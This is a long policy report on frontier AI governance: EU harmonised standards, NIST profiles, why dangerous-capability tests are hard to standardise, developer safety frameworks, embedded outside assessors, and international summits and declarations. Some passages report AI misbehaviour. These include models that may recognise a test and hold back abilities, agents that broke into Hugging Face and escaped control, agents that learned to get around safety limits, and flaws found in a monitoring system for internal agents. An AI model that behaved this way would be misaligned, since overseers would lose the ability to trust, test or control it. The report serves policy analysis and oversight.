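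CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency measure that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. If national bodies supported a draft at the consultation stage, the committee could skip the final vote and leave those bodies' comments for the next version. EN 18286 still went to a final vote.

Lawmakers cited the late standards when they postponed the high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they wrote that the delay in standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed. The first of these duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

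Many technical standards were unfinished in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, on 12 January 2027. If the European Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have less than eight months to adapt.

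### Standards for managing a company

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both standards for how a company is run. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It requires an organisation to assign roles, set up processes for handling risk and keep improving them, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). An auditor can check all this from records and interviews, so a company could earn a certificate without the auditor learning whether its model can, for example, break into a hospital's network.

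JTC 21 could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood, because the European Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act. The Commission found that the standard and the Act define risk in fundamentally different ways. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act treats it as potential harm to people's health, safety and rights. A lender whose software unfairly denied loans to a small group of applicants might see little risk to its own objectives, even though it had harmed those applicants.

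ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles range from secure design to safe disposal. The baseline is more specific than a general management standard because it addresses threats specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. But the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance.

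In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance. Its draft Cyber AI Profile includes advice on resisting attacks that use AI, which is relevant to the banks that supervisors have warned about such attacks. Comments on the preliminary version closed on 30 January 2026, according to Containment AI (2026), and NIST then began preparing a fuller draft. NIST is also writing a profile for operators of energy, water and transport systems, as ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported in April.

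NIST has shown interest in building security and identity checks into the protocols that connect AI agents to other software, according to the National Law Review. One candidate is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an agent use sources such as a company's files or databases. If every agent had to identify itself in the same way, a bank could more easily see which agent had opened a customer's records and revoke that agent's access.

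A NIST report lists methods for testing and evaluating AI among the areas that urgently need standards. It also outlines a way to find out whether a standard achieves its aims. This is useful because companies can adopt a standard widely without their products becoming safer.

| Document | What it covers | Status in 2026 | Presumption under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Managing a company that provides high-risk AI | Published in July, cited in October | Yes, for Article 17 |
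| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing any organisation that develops or uses AI | Published in 2023 | No |
| ETSI baseline | Security of AI models and systems | Published | No |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity risks and uses of AI | Draft | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing language models | Draft | No |

### Why tests of models are harder to standardise

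A testing standard has to let two competent laboratories examine the same model and reach similar results, which is difficult for dangerous capabilities. One example is the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026.

The result of a test of a model's hacking ability depends partly on the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. If one laboratory gives the model specialised hacking tools and a place to keep notes between steps, and another gives it only a basic command line, the second could easily conclude that the same model is much less dangerous. A standard could specify one harness, but attackers could build a better one.

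The result also depends on how much effort the testers put in. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so 3 in 10 is not the most it can achieve.

Chance matters too, because a model can respond differently to the same task each time. Suppose a standard classed a model as dangerous if it completed the attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run would still reach five in about 37% of such tests. The chance that two laboratories testing it would disagree is:

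2 × 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 0.47

If the laboratories each made 100 attempts, with a threshold of 50 successes, they would disagree only about 5% of the time. But each might have to pay for 10 billion tokens.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, for example if the network has no active defenders. It might then hold back an ability it would use elsewhere, or take risks it would avoid against a real company. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Running more attempts would not correct the result, because the same error would affect each one.

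Finally, tests go out of date. Soon after the April test, a model completed all the institute's simulations, and a test that every new model passes cannot show which models are more dangerous. AI cyber capabilities would double almost nine times in the 41 months that EN 18286 took, if they doubled every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest standardising the method of testing instead of expecting identical outputs. Laboratories would vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results changed. Developers would supply a packaged test environment that others could run, and testers would regularly update their simulated attacks. This would solve much of the problem of comparing results and some of the problem of outdated tests. It wouldn't settle how much hacking ability is too much, and it would do little about a model that behaves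 differently when tested.

Work has begun on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a testing standard that will cover benchmarking, which scores models on set tasks, and red teaming, a form of adversarial testing. James Gealy of the French non-profit SaferAI is one of its editors, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*.

### Speed, industry influence and paid access

Critics of relying on standards have a good argument that standards take too long to develop. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* finds that existing standards are often abstract, not designed for frontier AI and too slow to keep up with it. Europe has taken emergency measures to speed up the process, but according to CMS, some of the committee's own drafters thought this was likely to do serious harm. Slowness matters less for management standards, because a company will still need a clear chain of responsibility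 in five years. For tests, it would be safer to put the method in the standard and keep the individual tasks in a separate collection that experts can update every few months.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the European committee. The European Commission replied that writing the standards requires industry expertise and that companies are their main users. It also cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a body representing small businesses leads the group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning.

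The questionnaire is weak evidence, because an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission has no official figures on members' affiliations, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders can't check either side's claim. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). She still asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

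The third objection is that people may have to pay to read rules that affect them. National bodies sell copies of standards, and the income gives CEN and CENELEC a commercial interest in keeping the texts private. But in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose any standard it has cited, and it has now cited EN 18286.

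This answer works well for finished standards but poorly for drafts. The Commission argues that the ruling does not apply to drafts or meeting minutes because drafts have no legal effect. Anyone can comment during the public consultation, but the experts have made most of their choices by then.

### Standards specifically for frontier models

None of the published standards in the table is specific to frontier models. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, such as the loan software, but not the duties of developers of general-purpose models. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* shows that the Act allows standards for these models too. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has postponed them to see how the Code of Practice works first.

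Waiting to set a standard is reasonable while experts still disagree about the methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems that lack scientific or technical consensus from those where companies have failed to apply an agreed method. A committee can quickly write an agreed method into a standard, but if it settles a scientific dispute by vote, it may give legal weight to a bad test.

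The most direct attempt at a standard for frontier AI is a US project, INCITS 594202x. In June 2026 the US standards committee INCITS invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI, including the risk that it helps people carry out cyberattacks or create biological threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the project as covering the whole process of managing these risks. Gealy is also leading a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, an early stage at which a committee decides whether to write a standard.

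## Safety policies and outside assessment run by the industry

The largest developers had written safety frameworks for their own models while standards committees were still deciding what to standardise. The best argument for leaving this work to developers is that they know their models better than anyone else and can change their practices within weeks. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas the first AI Act standard took 41 months. Developers can also apply their own rules to models still in training, before most laws apply, and to dangers that no legislature has defined yet.

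But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them.

### From Seoul to the current frameworks

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

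Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since published one, so at least four of the Seoul signatories have not.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" capability before releasing it. A model with a "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

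Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The framework's third version, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation and expanded its discussion of models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

### Anthropic's policy, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

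Anthropic's staff judge whether a model has crossed either threshold by combining test results with other evidence, rather than by using a fixed test. They explain their conclusions in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic dropped the tests it had specified in advance in October 2024 because its most accurate tests kept changing.

Anthropic promises that models above the lower threshold will have safeguards at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. In May 2025, Anthropic applied these protections to a new model before determining that the model needed them.

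The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, then decide whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the same risk. OpenAI has a similar process. An internal group recommends safeguards, leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees both the group and the leaders. At both companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough also have to worry about falling behind competitors.

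### What the revisions tightened and loosened

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (2.2) | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | No general promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors do |
| April 2026 (3.2) | Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
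| July 2026 (3.4) | Anthropic must disclose where it has redacted a Risk Report | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance |

The February change is by far the most important. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it judges for itself whether it is that far ahead. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

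GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about these constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi objects that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions.

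Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but that is also a strong argument for a law that binds its competitors. Alex Bores proposed New York's RAISE Act to stop companies from going back on their promises, and Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy is close to what he feared. The state laws would not have prevented the rewrite, however, because they let developers weaken their frameworks.

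Another revision concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

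In July Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI was dramatically speeding up research but the overall pace stayed the same because other sources of progress had slowed. This makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the policy guarantees an outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. AI could therefore do most of Anthropic's research without triggering that guarantee, although the trust could still request a review.

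Anthropic has sometimes reported its own failures. Its log of policy changes lists a set of tests that it finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company concluded that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

Developers now also write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with Californian and EU law, and covers internally used models only "in some cases". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for pairing its main policy with a weaker compliance framework, in a list that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This separation is predictable, because fining companies that break their published frameworks gives them a reason to put their more ambitious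 promises elsewhere.

### Releasing a model to defenders first

A developer can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Its first users included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which could use it to look for flaws in their products before attackers had a comparable model.

Anthropic's announcement described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The maintainers fixed both, but almost all the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed at launch, so a head start is useful only if it lasts long enough for people to write and install the patches.

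Giving software makers priority is sensible, because one fix to an operating system protects every hospital and bank that installs it. But such a fix does not protect software that a bank wrote itself, and most banks did not get early access. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get early access to Mythos 5.1 either. A wider release would help more defenders but also increase the risk of theft and misuse. The developer decides how widely to release a model, sometimes under pressure from its own government, and the organisations it leaves out have no right of appeal.

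### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have worked with developers for years, usually testing a model shortly before its release. In a survey, for example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that these testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

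More time inside a company can reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. By contrast, the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

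In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give assessors "employee-like" access. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over assessors' reports, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

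Ten days later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

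Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the common arrangements, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

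| Assessor | Access | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Redactions; restrictions on using what employees tell them |
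| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one training run | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions; no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for analysing a model's inner workings | Problems during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

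Apollo's rule about employees could matter a great deal if, for instance, an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

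These arrangements fall short of OpenAI's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

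The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because these may be a company's most capable models. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its promises under the White House Accord. But the Accord calls for an outsider to check whether a company's controls work, and METR's study of one training run and Apollo's work on detection cover only part of that check.

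Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own assessors, and funding them can further reduce the assessors' independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluators but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

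According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them.

### Grades for the companies

Other outsiders rate companies without needing their permission. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it collected public evidence and survey answers on 33 indicators, and a panel of experts graded seven companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI rose to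 a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C.

Stanford University's narrower Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether developers disclose 100 items, such as how they obtained their training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that OpenAI described some of its methods but did not make clear exactly which ones it used.

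Companies score higher on both indexes when they disclose more, so a careful but secretive company could score poorly. The indexes are better for identifying companies that refuse to explain their practices than for identifying safe models. These editions came out before Mythos Preview.

### Slowing down together

Developers cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes technical reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, designing safeguards and using outside assessors. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company finds a way around its safeguards, the others can check whether it also works on theirs. But members do not have to follow the forum's reports, and the forum does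 not check whether they do.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 people who work at AI companies called for tools to control the pace of AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and presented embedded assessors as the first step. The assessors could help, because no company will want to slow down unless it can check that its competitors are doing the same.

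An agreement between competitors to delay their products is legally difficult because it looks much like a cartel, whose members limit supply to keep prices high. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

The objection is strongest against a joint decision on when to release models or how fast to train them. Sharing details of a security flaw is much easier to defend, because it does not limit what anyone sells. Anthropic has promised to delay a model if all its competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. This promise is also easier to defend than a joint agreement, because Anthropic made it alone, but it is weaker because no competitor has to respond.

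The US government could remove much of the legal risk by sponsoring a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that join a defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers used such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. One for AI would need the support of an administration that has repeatedly said it does not want to slow innovation.

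## Agreements and institutions between countries

An agreement among American companies to slow down would not bind a developer in China or France, so several governments have sought rules that apply across borders. By early December 2026 they had produced scientific reports, a network of testing institutes and a series of declarations, but no treaty on frontier models.

### The case for joint rules

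A model trained in one country can do damage in any other, and the victims' government may have no power over the developer. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as his reason for supporting international safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Models have already attacked European computer systems after escaping their developers' control, according to the open letter that Pour Demain and other groups sent to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises.

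National laws also cannot fully protect a country from dangerous models developed elsewhere. If a developer anywhere publishes the weights of such a model, people everywhere can download it, so everyone's protection depends on the most lenient country with a capable developer. Yet each government has a reason not to be much stricter than the rest, because developers might move or hold back their products. If every major country required a month of testing, a developer could not avoid it by moving from one to another.

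### The case against

The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and the country that is ahead has less reason to accept limits. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said the United States was leading by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

A country that kept to an agreement while its rival secretly broke it could end up worse off than with no agreement. An international limit on AI training would therefore need reliable compliance checks, which barely exist.

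Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, during which companies would carry on as before. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. This would be quicker, but European and American prosecutors can do little about a developer that has no staff or business in either place. Governments can also negotiate while prosecutors enforce existing laws.

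### The summits

The first two AI summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, were mostly about safety. The third, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much more about investment. Fifty-eight countries signed its final statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. The Élysée, the French president's office, also listed the AI company Hugging Face among the signatories.

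The United States and Britain refused to sign the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. According to Olson's *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, a British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Olson found the British reason more sensible, because AI is developing so fast without clear guardrails, and complained that the statement focused more on economic opportunity than on the safety measures from earlier summits. The signatories also limited the statement to civil uses of AI, excluding military ones.

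India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed the 2026 summit's closing declaration, which was also voluntary and therefore easier for both to sign.

### Shared evidence and shared testing

The summits' most useful products may be those that governments did not have to sign, such as the International AI Safety Report. Governments at Bletchley commissioned this review of the scientific evidence, which is led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still use the same evidence, though they can also ignore it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to Olson that the Paris summit had failed to address the report's security concerns.

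Government testers coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia and Canada, two of its founding members, led its work on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Members can agree on how to test a model, but the network cannot force a developer to provide one. Britain's institute, one of the most experienced testers, appears to have lacked access to Mythos 5.1 because of a White House request.

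### The United Nations

UN members agreed in September 2024 to hold a global dialogue on AI governance as part of a wider agreement, the Global Digital Compact. Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to set up a scientific panel as well "without delay" (News, *UN chief urges immediate action on global AI governance*, 2025). The dialogue and the panel did not start publicly until July 2026.

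The panel has 40 members from around the world. Guterres said its job was to separate "science from slop", according to Gokmen (2026), in *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*. The first Global Dialogue followed a week later in Geneva and had many subjects to cover. Guterres spoke about jobs, elections, data centres' energy use and a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Africanews' *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation* (2026). Such a forum gives every country a say, including the many without a frontier developer, but it is poorly suited to working out how to test a model.

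The panel's first brief, on 21 September, was much more specific. It examined the Hugging Face incident and concluded that agents could come to understand their developers' safety limits and find ways around them, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The panel also found that people had neglected basic cyber security, but it did not predict a catastrophe. It recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power: restricting the agent's tools, logging what it does, monitoring it and having a way to cut it off. The brief came two months after the incident, which is fast for the UN, but developers do not have to follow its advice.

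The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They and the other leaders who endorsed it want developers to face mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

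*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the call had 22 endorsements at launch, including from Germany, Australia and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers. The leaders did not specify thresholds or create the oversight institution. A day later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

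### Washington and Beijing

China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in late 2025, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has not backed it, and the two governments have made more progress in bilateral talks.

At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

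Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and both sides confirmed this in writing. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised another exchange by November.

The incident channel between the United States and China is modest but could be valuable. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack and prepare to retaliate. A quick call from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check in their own logs, might prevent that. Neither government has said publicly which incidents it would report or how quickly.

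Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The closest Chinese wording comes from a Xinhua report, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that Xi told Trump they should work together to ensure that "AI remains under human control". That phrase could refer to civilian AI as easily as to weapons.

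The only public evidence for the agreement is one American official's account on television, which makes the agreement weaker than the 2024 promise. It is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human participation is enough. If an officer approved 100 targets proposed by an AI system in one minute, a human would have been involved but would have had almost no time to check each target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

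The US and China remained rivals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies, some of them by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing a Canadian government statement, lists ten companies that also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also joined.

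ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in the most detail. Developers are to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and on loss of control. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

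The repository would be an improvement because outsiders could compare models more easily. The promise on liability could matter more in the long run, if any government keeps it.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes. Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the meeting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian government's list does not include it.

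Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about most of these promises, since a developer could delay an evaluation by a year without missing a deadline.

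### Proposals for something more permanent

At a meeting on AI in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight, as Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

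The EU hopes that American politics will help it secure a global pact on AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres contributed. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that Brussels has since renewed its push for a pact. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, thinks working with Congress offers a way forward, though a slow one. Her caution is justified because the US president negotiates treaties and ratifying one takes two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could more plausibly pass a testing law that resembled Europe's, but Trump could veto it.

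Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI to be prominent on its agenda, according to Libnanews.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a Technology Stability Board in September, modelled on the Financial Stability Board (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate AI models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December, days after a cyberattack on Canadian government systems, Solomon called the board urgent but would not confirm that it would be created (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

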